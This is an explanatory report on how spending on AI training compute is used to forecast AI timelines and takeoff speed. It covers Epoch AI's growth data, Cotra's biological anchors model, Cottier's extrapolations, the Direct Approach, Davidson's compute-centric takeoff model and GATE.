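# Training compute spending as an indicator for forecasting AI timelines and takeoff

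## What training spending measures and why forecasters watch it

Training spending is the money an AI developer pays for the computation that produces a model. It has grown very fast. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI development, estimates that this computation cost about $2 million for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and about $500 million for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Some forecasters use this growth to judge when much more capable AI will arrive (AI "timelines") and how long its effects will then take to grow from notable to overwhelming (the "takeoff"). They do so because computing power is a main input to AI progress, and spending on it is easier to track than research ideas. The reliability of spending as an indicator depends on what the money buys.

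### From dollars to effective compute

A modern AI model consists largely of a huge set of numbers called parameters. Training sets them by trial and error. The computer tries the model on some examples, measures how far off the output is, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, an introduction for lay readers, describes training similarly and stresses that it costs a lot of money. A training run is one such computation from start to finish. Developers make many experimental runs before the "final" one, whose result they release, and cost estimates usually cover only the final run.

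The size of a training run, called its training compute, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. Growth of 0.5 OOMs a year means multiplying by about 3.2 every year. Frontier models are those with the most training compute, and Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was in the top ten when it was released.

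How many operations a dollar buys depends on the hardware. Price-performance is the computing speed, in FLOP per second, that a dollar's worth of chips provides, and it rises as manufacturers bring out better chips. To turn speed into a number of operations, one also has to know how long the chips will work and how much of their peak speed the training software gets out of them. Ben Cottier, in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), assumed two years and 35%. As long as those two numbers hold steady, FLOP per dollar grows at the same rate as price-performance, and the first of two simple equations follows:

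*training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar*

Training cost rose about 250-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, while training compute rose about 1,600-fold, so a dollar bought six or seven times as many operations in 2025 as in 2020.

Operations differ in what they achieve, too. Better methods and better data let developers reach the same performance with less compute, and this is what algorithmic efficiency means in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A good illustration comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post of February 2026: OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge. To put old and new models on one scale, forecasters credit the newer one with the extra compute that it would have needed under the older methods. That gives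 the second equation, in which efficiency is relative to some base year:

*effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency*

### How the growth rates combine

Because the factors multiply, their yearly growth rates also multiply, and in OOMs they add. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, lists a rate for each term of the first equation.

| Quantity | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Period |
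|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 0.54 | no start date given |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 | since 2023 |
| Product of these two | 5.2× | 0.72 | |
| Training compute, as observed | 5× | 0.70 | since 2020 |

The fit is good, but the rates cover different periods, so the decimals aren't reliable. The hardware rate comes from chips sold between 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that rate is 36% to 66% a year, which alone would put the product anywhere from 4.8× to 5.8×. Price-performance barely changed until mid-2024, then began doubling yearly as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate spending. An older Epoch AI estimate has the cost of large models growing at only 2.4× a year. Using that figure in the first row would lower the product to 3.6×.

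Another reason not to make too much of the match is that analysts often calculate cost from compute. They seldom have an invoice, so they divide an estimate of a run's FLOP by FLOP per dollar. Cottier did this in 2023 and pointed out that subtracting the growth rate of price-performance (0.12 OOMs a year) from that of compute (0.7) gives a similar growth rate for cost. When cost is calculated this way, the first equation has to hold, so the match doesn't confirm it.

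The second equation adds the least certain number, the growth rate of software efficiency. The newsletter post's best guess is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. If that is right, effective compute grows about 50× a year, and spending supplies roughly a third of the growth, counted in OOMs. Spending's share is more than half at the low end of the interval and less than a quarter at the high end. The interval is wide because companies often keep their training compute secret and because models max out the usual tests within a few years, which leaves few models to compare over a long period.

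Gains in algorithmic efficiency, however, may themselves depend on budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023 to two innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The larger was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds at the scale of real products, part of the apparent progress in algorithms is a result of spending, and a freeze in budgets would slow efficiency gains as well as compute growth. This is uncertain because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusion relies on extrapolating them to 10²³.

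### Why count dollars as well as operations

FLOP are a better predictor of a model's capabilities than dollars. In 2024, Epoch AI described compute as the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. Spending data help forecasters judge whether growth in compute can continue. If training compute grows fivefold in a year, chips may have become five times cheaper while budgets stayed flat, or developers may have spent five times as much at unchanged chip prices. The resulting models could be identical. But in the first case developers spent nothing extra and can continue for as long as chips improve, while in the second they risked five times as much money as last year and will have to increase spending fivefold again to keep pace.

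Cottier argues for studying dollars because, as computation gets cheaper, a FLOP count becomes a worse measure of what a developer gives up for a training run. The inflation-adjusted dollar cost shows how expensive a run is in real terms and how willing a developer is to pay for it. He thought this would help forecasters because the rate of AI progress depends on economic conditions as well as on how hard the research is. He also thought it would help them judge who might be first to build transformative AI, since the cost determines who can afford to build AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution.

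Spending also has a ceiling, set by the size of the economy, which FLOP counts do not show. Few people could say whether a run of 10³⁰ FLOP is affordable, and the answer changes every time chips improve. A $233 billion run is easier to judge because it would cost 1% of the United States' GDP in 2021, the threshold that Cottier used for the extent of global investment in AI. A determined government could spend more than 1% of GDP but not more than 100%, and spending that multiplies by 3.5 each year would grow from 1% to 100% in under four years.

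Spending estimates provide more information than compute estimates, but they also add error. Developers publish even less about their costs than about their compute, and a company like Google, which designs its own chips, pays a different amount for computation than it charges customers for the same computation.

### The 2018 trend line and the replies to it

The debate goes back to OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published on 16 May 2018. OpenAI had estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems and found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000×. Moore's law, the rule that chips double in power about every two years, would have given 7×. Better chips explained part of the gap, but most of it arose because researchers had found ways to use more chips in parallel and had been willing to pay for them. OpenAI accepted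 that cost would eventually limit the trend. It still saw room for several more years of growth, because the hardware behind the largest runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars and the world was spending $1 trillion a year on hardware.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimates how many more years the growth in training compute could continue. Compute was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment had to be rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, including experiments. At that rate, spending would in five to six years reach $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, roughly the share spent on the Manhattan Project, which he took as the ceiling. Private companies would run out of money sooner, in 3.5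 to 4.5 years, and even a thousandfold drop in hardware prices would extend the trend by only three or four years. *AI and Compute*, a later report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended the 2018 trend to the absurd point where a single model would cost as much as the entire US GDP, which would happen by June 2026, or by May 2027 if compute per dollar doubled every two years.

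The trend broke well before the money ran out, and before the dates Carey had offered as upper bounds. Epoch AI dates a slowdown at the frontier to around 2018, after which training compute grew about 4.2× a year. Its tentative explanation is that early experiments were small for the hardware that already existed, so developers could scale up cheaply until they needed large dedicated clusters.

Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (revised February 2019) objected to the optimistic reading of compute growth. If compute had been growing faster than people thought, then each unit had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was less sustainable. He noted that in most sciences, people take fast-rising inputs as bad news about future research. His logic is sound and still applies to any spending figure, but his expectation that progress would slow along with compute growth,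 and disappoint, has held up poorly. Compute growth did slow, yet the best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

### Three uses of one number

Carey and Garfinkel studied the same curve but asked different questions about it. Forecasters have since used training spending in three ways, each requiring different evidence.

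A starting cost, a growth rate and a ceiling are enough to estimate how long spending can keep growing at its present rate. One divides the distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), by the OOMs added each year. Cottier started from $3.27 million for Google's Minerva in mid-2022. At 0.49 OOMs a year, spending would reach his ceiling of $233 billion in 2032, but at 0.2, the rate he found for the largest systems alone, it would take until 2047. If one starts from $500 million for Grok 4 in July 2025 and assumes growth of 3.5× a year, spending reaches the same ceiling in mid-2030. Forecasting capability requires an additional link between compute and capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that growth in a model's time horizon stays proportional to growth in compute. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model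 completes at a stated success rate. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, the paper finds that slower compute growth delays milestones, with longer delays for longer tasks and for higher reliability.

For forecasters looking for an early sign of takeoff, a change in the spending trend matters more than the level of spending. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, defines takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, this has more economic impact, the impact attracts more investment, and the investment pays for better AI. If this loop has started, training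 budgets should grow faster. But they would also grow faster if investors merely expected it to start, so a jump in spending alone would not show that it has.

The oldest of these uses in formal modelling is as an input to a timeline model. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, as Epoch AI summarizes it, estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI and when somebody will be able and willing to buy that much. The timing depends on algorithmic progress, falling prices and willingness to spend, the same three factors as in the two equations above. The compute requirement is much harder to estimate, and Cotra considered six hypotheses for it, all based on the human brain or its evolution.

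## Timeline models that use spending as an input

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, set out her model in a 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, she defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Later models mostly keep her structure and change the inputs.

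### From a compute requirement to a date

Matthew Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* explains the six biological comparisons, or "anchors", that Cotra used to estimate the compute requirement with 2020 training methods. Among these, the lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs during childhood. The evolution anchor is the computation evolution performed from the first organisms with neurons to humans. The genome anchor ties the model's parameter count to the amount of information in the human genome.

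The other three anchors assume that a transformative model would do about as much computation per second as a human brain, with an allowance for less efficient algorithms. They differ in how long the model has to run before it gets one useful piece of feedback, and longer runs require more computation for each piece. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while a model that learns to manage research projects may not get any for months.

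Cotra weighted each anchor and combined them into one probability distribution over FLOP. Barnett notes that the distribution gives non-negligible probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

She then forecast how much compute the biggest spender could buy in each year. She expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below what the biggest spender can afford by then. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's best-guess inputs give about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. These are probabilities that somebody could afford the compute, which isn't quite the same as somebody having built the AI, but Cotra's overall median was also 2050.

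### How Cotra derived her spending path

Cotra forecast that the compute for the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, and her conservative estimate was $300 million. According to Hadshar, Cotra's reasons for the $1 billion figure were that it fitted the trend OpenAI had published in 2018 and that companies like Google could afford it. She also thought there was enough excitement about AI for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that earned little.

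For the years after 2025, Cotra based her spending estimates on how much a company could raise. The leading technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had market values about ten times as large. They could probably borrow up to half of their market value, and they would grow if AI kept improving. She concluded that by 2040 one company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to build transformative AI. She guessed that a whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final training run, which left about $100 billion for that run.

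Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years. Cotra uses a doubling time of 2 years in her written argument. Hadshar lists 2.5 years as the model's input, and Cotra agreed, when she reviewed the comparison, that it made sense to treat this as the rate from 2025 onwards. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, spending would reach $181 billion in 2040 if it doubled every 2 years and $64 billion if it doubled every 2.5 years.

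Cotra capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. She assumed that once spending reached this cap, it would grow only as fast as that economy, at 3% a year.

The spending path after 2025 is based on what a company could afford rather than on an extrapolation of past spending. It assumes that a company has already spent $1 billion and has an incentive to build transformative AI. Spending then doubles every 2 to 2.5 years, or grows 1.3× to 1.4× a year, which is slower than the current 3.5× a year on Epoch AI's dashboard.

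In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Her most important reason was that she had come to think AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it would soon lead to AI that could automate the rest of science. This reason had little to do with spending.

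She also corrected her estimate of the price of compute. Her 2020 figure was based on the rental price of Nvidia's V100 chip. The newer A100 was 2 to 3 times as powerful, big companies paid a half to a third of the listed price, and developers were getting about half of their chips' peak speed, where she had assumed a third. Together, these changes meant that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had thought. She now gave more weight to the possibility that profitable AI products would attract investment beyond the old trend. But technology shares had just fallen sharply, and she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was slightly less likely than before.

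### A worked date

In 2020, Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP and expected that amount to double every 2.5 years, reaching 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. A billion dollars would then buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took close to that much compute and cost roughly half a billion dollars. If spending also doubles every 2.5 years, training compute doubles every 1.25 years.

If transformative AI needs 10³⁰ FLOP, training compute must grow 2,500-fold from its 2025 level, or double 11.3 times. At 1.25 years per doubling, that takes 14.1 years, until 2039, before counting any gains in algorithms. The table varies only the growth in spending. Spending is capped at 1% of US GDP, a ceiling that starts at $233 billion in 2021 and rises 3% a year.

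| Growth in spending after 2025 | Years to 10³⁰ FLOP | Date | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 2053 | $1 billion |
| Doubles every 5 years | 18.8 | 2044 | $14 billion |
| Doubles every 2.5 years | 14.1 | 2039 | $50 billion |
| Doubles every 2 years | 12.5 | 2038 | $77 billion |
| Doubles every year | 8.1 | 2033 | $270 billion |
| 3.5× a year up to the ceiling | 7.4 | 2032 | $330 billion |

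Faster spending growth brings the date forward here, but with diminishing returns. Compared with a flat budget, doubling spending every 2.5 years brings the date forward by 14 years. Doubling it every year gains another six years. Growth of 3.5× a year gains less than one year more, because spending reaches its ceiling in 2029 and most of the remaining growth in compute has to come from cheaper hardware.

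The level of spending matters less than its growth rate. Cost estimates are rough, but a twofold error in the 2025 spending estimate moves the date in the 2039 case by only 15 months. A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves it by about four years. Cotra's nearly tenfold correction to the price of compute would move the date from 2039 to 2035.

Algorithmic progress moves the date at least as much. With Cotra's original prices, halving the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years brings the date forward from 2039 to 2034 or 2035. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, identifies this rate as her biggest mistake and puts the real efficiency gain at about 3× a year. The example gives 2030 at that rate and 2028 at Epoch AI's newer best guess of 10× a year.

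### Cottier's date for a run that costs 1% of GDP

Cottier's 2023 forecast takes over Cotra's ceiling but leaves out the compute requirement. It dates only the year in which a single training run costs that much. His plain extrapolation from Minerva fits on one line:

*2022.5 + (11.37 − 6.51) / 0.49 ≈ 2032*

The numbers in brackets are the ceiling and Minerva's cost, both in dollars and written as powers of ten. The yearly growth is 0.49 orders of magnitude. The 90% interval runs from 2031 to 2036.

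Cottier called this extrapolation naive. The growth rate came from all 124 systems in his data, most of which were cheap. His fitted trend runs from two cents in 2009 to $80,000 in 2022, far below what the leading developers were paying. Among the 25 largest systems, spending had grown by only 0.2 OOMs a year since 2015. The two growth rates can't both continue, because ordinary systems would soon cost more than the largest ones. Cottier thought the difference came mainly from the way he had selected the large systems, which favoured outliers. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were so expensive for their time that later systems look less extreme. He still believed that spending on the largest systems had grown more slowly.

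His own forecast therefore started higher, at $380 million in 2025 rather than the plain trend's $60 million, and assumed slower growth of 0.2 OOMs a year. This put the $233 billion run in 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. Before he took other people's views into account, he had used $200 million and 0.3 OOMs a year, which gave 2036. He warned that the adjustments rested partly on intuition. The interval spans 29 years even though the question involves only money, which shows how much the date depends on the growth rate.

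This calculation estimates when budgets will no longer be able to grow much faster than the economy. It does not imply that AI becomes transformative when a run costs $233 billion. The ceiling is a judgment based on two government programmes, and a government might raise spending towards it suddenly, which a trend line fitted to company budgets would not predict. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a unified national project could bring forward a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP from the end of the decade to the end of 2027. As a share of US GDP, the project would cost less per year than NASA did during the Apollo programme.

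### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI released a model that works much like Cotra's but replaces the biological anchors with a scaling law, a formula that predicts how well a language model will do from its size and the amount of data. The formula comes from experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022:

*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers fitted to their results. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because human writing is never fully predictable. As N and D grow, the other two terms shrink towards zero and the model's writing gets harder to tell apart from a person's.

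Epoch AI used this to estimate a compute requirement. Its method considers a hypothetical judge who reads a text and tries to tell whether a human expert or a model wrote it. The closer the loss is to E, the more the judge has to read to be sure. If the judge still can't tell after reading something as long as a scientific paper, the model can presumably do the kind of thinking that goes into one. Epoch AI considers scientific research a strong candidate for a task that would transform the economy if AI could do it.

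It is uncertain how many tokens the judge would have to read and how much more text a human judge would need than an ideal one. Epoch AI used an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the length, compared with about 5,600 in a typical paper. Its median assumption was that people need 53 times as much text as an ideal judge. It took both distributions from polls of its own staff and called the second one perhaps the most subjective number in the model. The Direct Approach therefore has a firmer basis than a comparison with evolution, but it still relies on guesswork to get from predicting text to transforming the economy.

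The method gives a soft upper limit on the compute required, since some ways to automate reasoning may need less compute than imitating human text. Epoch AI allowed for this by multiplying each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths, so that a requirement of 10³² FLOP would become 10³⁰. It also lowered the probability of requirements around 10²⁵ FLOP or less, because developers had already trained a model with about that much compute and it was not transformative.

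On the spending side, the largest run of 2023 costs $61 million, an estimate based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Spending then grows towards a ceiling, this time a share of world output, with an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46%. On Epoch AI's figure for world output, that means anything from $16 billion to $1.7 trillion, with a median of about $165 billion, not far from Cotra's 1% of US GDP. Spending doesn't stop abruptly at the ceiling:

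*I = l × (1 − e^(−v/l))*

Here v is what a run would cost if the trend continued unchecked, l is the ceiling and I is what the developer actually spends. While v is far below l, spending follows the trend. When v reaches l, spending is at 63% of the ceiling and its growth is already slowing.

Epoch AI then ran the model many times, drawing new values for the uncertain inputs each time. For each year, it counted the runs in which spending, multiplied by FLOP per dollar and by the gain from algorithms, exceeded the compute requirement. Uncertainty about spending therefore affects the final dates, which it doesn't in Cotra's version. The model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The median date was 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival before 2025 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2084. Epoch AI described these results as an extrapolation of trends, not as its overall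 view.

An earlier version of the model put the median at 2036, with a 70% probability by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its 80% interval for spending growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246% a year. The old interval followed the trend for the very largest training runs, and the new one followed the trend for all significant runs. The same choice accounts for the difference between 2047 and 2032 in Cottier's extrapolations. Epoch AI also raised its estimate of algorithmic progress in the October update, so the seven-year shift isn't all due to spending. But much of it came from the decision about which past runs to count, and none came from new information about brains or scaling laws.

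### How much a spending figure can narrow the date

Barnett's main objection to Cotra's model was that it understates uncertainty. Her estimate of the compute required spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, but she uses a single best guess for each of hardware prices, algorithms and spending. He argued that realistic uncertainty in those three inputs would make the final range much wider. Before 2020 he had thought advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the report barely changed his view. He also expected hardware prices to halve every three to four years, while Cotra assumed 2.5 years. With a halving time of 3.5 years, the date in the example moves from 2039 to 2041. One commenter pointed out that extra uncertainty widens the range in both directions, so it should also make transformative AI before 2030 more likely.

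If Barnett is right about the compute requirement, a more accurate spending series would improve forecasts only to a limited extent. Spending can grow by 2.7 orders of magnitude between the $500 million for Grok 4 and the $233 billion ceiling, while the range that Barnett describes for the requirement covers 26. If transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP in the worked example, the date is 2070 whether spending doubles every year or every 2.5 years, because spending reaches the ceiling before 2050 in both cases and buys the same amount of compute from then on. Unless early spending also speeds up research, the path to the ceiling makes no difference to the date for a requirement that high, but it makes a large difference for one that budgets can reach while they are still growing, like the 10³⁰ FLOP in the table.

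Astral Codex Ten defends the model by arguing that the extreme anchors largely cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that works on tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the estimates. This is a good defence of the median but not of the width of the range, and Astral Codex Ten admits that the central value may have been lucky.

A better argument, also from that article, is that growth rates matter more than the anchors. In the 2039 case, each extra order of magnitude in the requirement adds about four years. The article puts recent growth in effective compute at 10.7× a year, and at that rate each one adds about a year. When growth is fast, uncertainty about the requirement therefore changes the forecast less. But part of that growth comes from rising budgets, so it must slow once budgets reach the ceiling.

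Barnett quotes a broader claim by Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes. Karnofsky argues that if Cotra's trends hold, even some of her most demanding anchors become affordable this century, so one can take the possibility of transformative AI this century seriously without knowing which anchor is right. Barnett replied that this depends mostly on Cotra's optimistic forecast for hardware prices, and that the evolution anchor remains unaffordable under her conservative assumptions. He seems right about the most demanding anchors, but the less demanding ones become affordable even under less optimistic forecasts.

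Hadshar kept the compute requirement in Cotra's model but replaced the other inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament, which moved the median from 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending was the biggest cause of the shift. The later date depends on Cotra's requirement, and Hadshar notes that with a low enough requirement, the tournament's inputs are also consistent with very short timelines.

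Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the method entirely. He expected a new approach to make a compute requirement based on 2020 methods irrelevant, and he expected researchers to find it before the 2050s because so many people would be looking. Astral Codex Ten concluded in February 2026 that no such break had happened and that progress had stayed smooth enough to measure in effective compute. Smooth progress keeps this kind of model usable, but it doesn't show how much compute is required.

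Spending can still be informative, because each much larger model that turns out not to be transformative rules out a little more of the low end of the range. Epoch AI's adjustment at 10²⁵ FLOP reflects this. Budgets help determine how quickly it happens. Cotra used a similar idea to defend her 2022 probabilities, which were 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Readers objected that the chance per year fell too steeply, from 3.75 percentage points before 2040 to one point afterwards. She answered that spending was rising fast because it had started low, and that such growth couldn't continue without transformative AI to pay for it. Once runs cost tens of billions of dollars, she argued, both budgets and the probability would grow more slowly.

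One reader agreed with Cotra but thought she would have to be very sure that the slowdown would come around 2040. Cotra expected spending to become hard to raise in the 2040s or 2050s, but this may happen sooner, since spending would reach Cottier's ceiling in 2030 if it kept growing at the recent rate of 3.5× a year. By Cotra's reasoning, the period in which transformative AI is most likely to arrive would then be shorter and nearer.

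## What takeoff models say spending would show

The timeline models use a spending path that the forecaster chooses in advance, while takeoff models let progress in AI affect spending. AI that does useful work attracts money and speeds up research, and both bring the next system sooner. Each takeoff model therefore implies a path for training spending, and these paths differ greatly.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

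Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy models takeoff as a distance crossed at some speed, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

The distance is the "effective FLOP gap", which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train the AI at the end of takeoff than the AI at its start. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, and he finds anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence for these estimates is thin. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests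 one or two.

The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run, which is the sum of the growth in software efficiency, in FLOP per dollar and in spending on that run. Davidson splits the spending again:

*spending on the largest run = world spending on compute × the share that goes to the largest run*

In Davidson's model, investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, well before takeoff begins. From then on, world spending on compute doubles about every three years and the share going to the largest training run about triples each year, so spending on that run grows 3.7× a year. Davidson also gives the share's growth rate as 72%. Under his convention of continuous compounding, that means the share only about doubles each year, and spending on the largest run grows 2.6× a year. The lower figure fits his overall results better.

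The share can't keep growing this fast, because it can't exceed 100%. Davidson thought it would have room to grow only 10- to 100-fold by 2030, and a tenfold rise takes two or three years at these rates. After that, training spending grows about 1.25× a year, up to a cap near 1% of world output, or roughly $1 trillion.

When AI automates a share *x* of the tasks in an activity, people can concentrate on the rest, so output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). With unlimited AI labour, the factor is at most 1/(1 − *x*)³, because the remaining human tasks limit output. Automating half of the tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8. Davidson applies the same reasoning to the whole economy and to research on chips and software, where machinery or experimental compute also limits output.

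With human investment alone, a simple version of the model gives a takeoff of 8 years, and a more careful version gives 12. Adding automation shortens takeoff to 5 years. When Davidson drew the uncertain inputs at random 10,000 times, the median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 and a tenth above 12.5. After adjusting for what the model omits, he put the median at 3 years, with an even wider spread.

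His figures also give a rough path for training spending. It grows 2.6× to 3.7× a year after the wake-up, then about 1.25× a year once the share stops rising. Growth speeds up again late in takeoff because automation makes the economy grow faster, and he adds any extra economic growth to spending growth. With his median growth rates for world output, training spending would grow about 1.6× a year two years before full automation and more than 3× in the last year. This late speedup is doubtful. He warns that his output figures are too high because the model has no delay between developing AI and deploying it.

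Spending is hard to use as an alarm because it already grows 3.5× a year, the pace Davidson expected after the wake-up. Investors may have woken up early, or AI may be further along than it looks, and we can't tell which from spending alone. If the wake-up has happened, the next visible change in his model is a slowdown in spending growth, which could come in the middle of takeoff. A forecaster waiting for spending to accelerate might find that slowdown reassuring.

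Software efficiency and FLOP per dollar give a clearer signal. This table shows Davidson's median doubling times, in years, at various distances from full automation. The last column shows the doubling times implied by recent growth rates, using Epoch AI's 1.49× a year for chips, its best guess of 10× a year for software, and 3% a year for world output.

| Quantity | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before | Recent |
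|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Software efficiency | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 23 |

Taken literally, Davidson's model places today's software about a year before full automation, chips two to five years before, and the economy more than ten years before. These three estimates can't all be right. Davidson deliberately assumed slow software progress, with efficiency initially doubling only every 2.5 years, so a fast rate today partly shows that his starting rate was too low. A better test is whether each series speeds up relative to its own past.

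Davidson calls his assumptions about investment "hacky" because his model doesn't represent why anyone would invest. Spending growth is not among the seven inputs he lists as most important for takeoff speed, but it does matter for the fastest takeoffs. Takeoffs of under a year come mostly from simulations where the gap is small and a developer can cross much of it just by moving more of the world's chips into one training run.

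### GATE and the return on investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy, fills a gap in Davidson's work by treating investment as a choice. An imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on chips and algorithms. The planner picks the path that gives people the most consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption.

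The model's technical paper, also titled *GATE* (2025), borrows the FLOP gap from Davidson. Below a threshold, more training compute automates nothing new. Above it, the share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with each order of magnitude:

*share automated = initial share + (1 − initial share) × (OOMs past the threshold / FLOP gap)*

Research spending makes chips and algorithms improve faster, with diminishing returns. Better algorithms raise the value of all chips already installed, while better hardware designs help only with new purchases. Hardware loses about 30% of its value a year, and the cost of adding compute rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, because the chip factories have to be built first. These costs should discourage the planner from spending everything at once.

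According to Epoch AI, investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level of early 2025, with most of it coming before AI produces much of value. With the default settings of Epoch AI's model, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, as the optimal AI investment for 2025. These figures are so high because the world pays people about $50 trillion a year for their work, so bringing full automation forward by even a short time can justify a very large investment.

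Actual investment was far below this. OpenAI's Stargate project, at $500 billion, is a small fraction of it. Potlogea and Ho tested two explanations for the gap. The optimum barely changed when they assumed that developers capture only a fraction of the value of their research, but it fell to about 15% of world output when they assumed that investors also doubt whether full automation is possible. Potlogea and Ho couldn't find the main cause of the remaining gap but concluded that the world may be investing too little.

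That conclusion seems to rely too heavily on the model. The planner invests so much because it foresees explosive growth, and Potlogea and Ho consider GATE's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. If that growth isn't believable, the investment it pays for isn't either. Epoch AI also tells users that GATE's outputs are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts.

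The order of events is more useful than the amounts. If investors respond to expected returns, AI investment should rise before AI revenue does, and the money should come from other kinds of investment. GATE's figure covers all AI hardware, including the chips that run finished models, so the comparable series is AI investment as a share of world output. The cost of a single training run could miss most of the change. Training might even shrink at the end, because the model's planner stops training once AI can do every task and there is nothing left to automate.

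### Takeoff driven by software

In both of these models, algorithms improve while the amount of hardware grows. In a third account, takeoff needs little new hardware. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, it can improve the algorithms, and the improved AI can do still more research on the same chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort has to grow to keep it improving. Software probably improves faster than the required effort grows, so automated AI research could produce dramatically better AI within months with a fixed amount of computing power. Whether it does depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does the research, each doubling takes less time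 than the one before when *r* is above 1, and more time when *r* is below 1.

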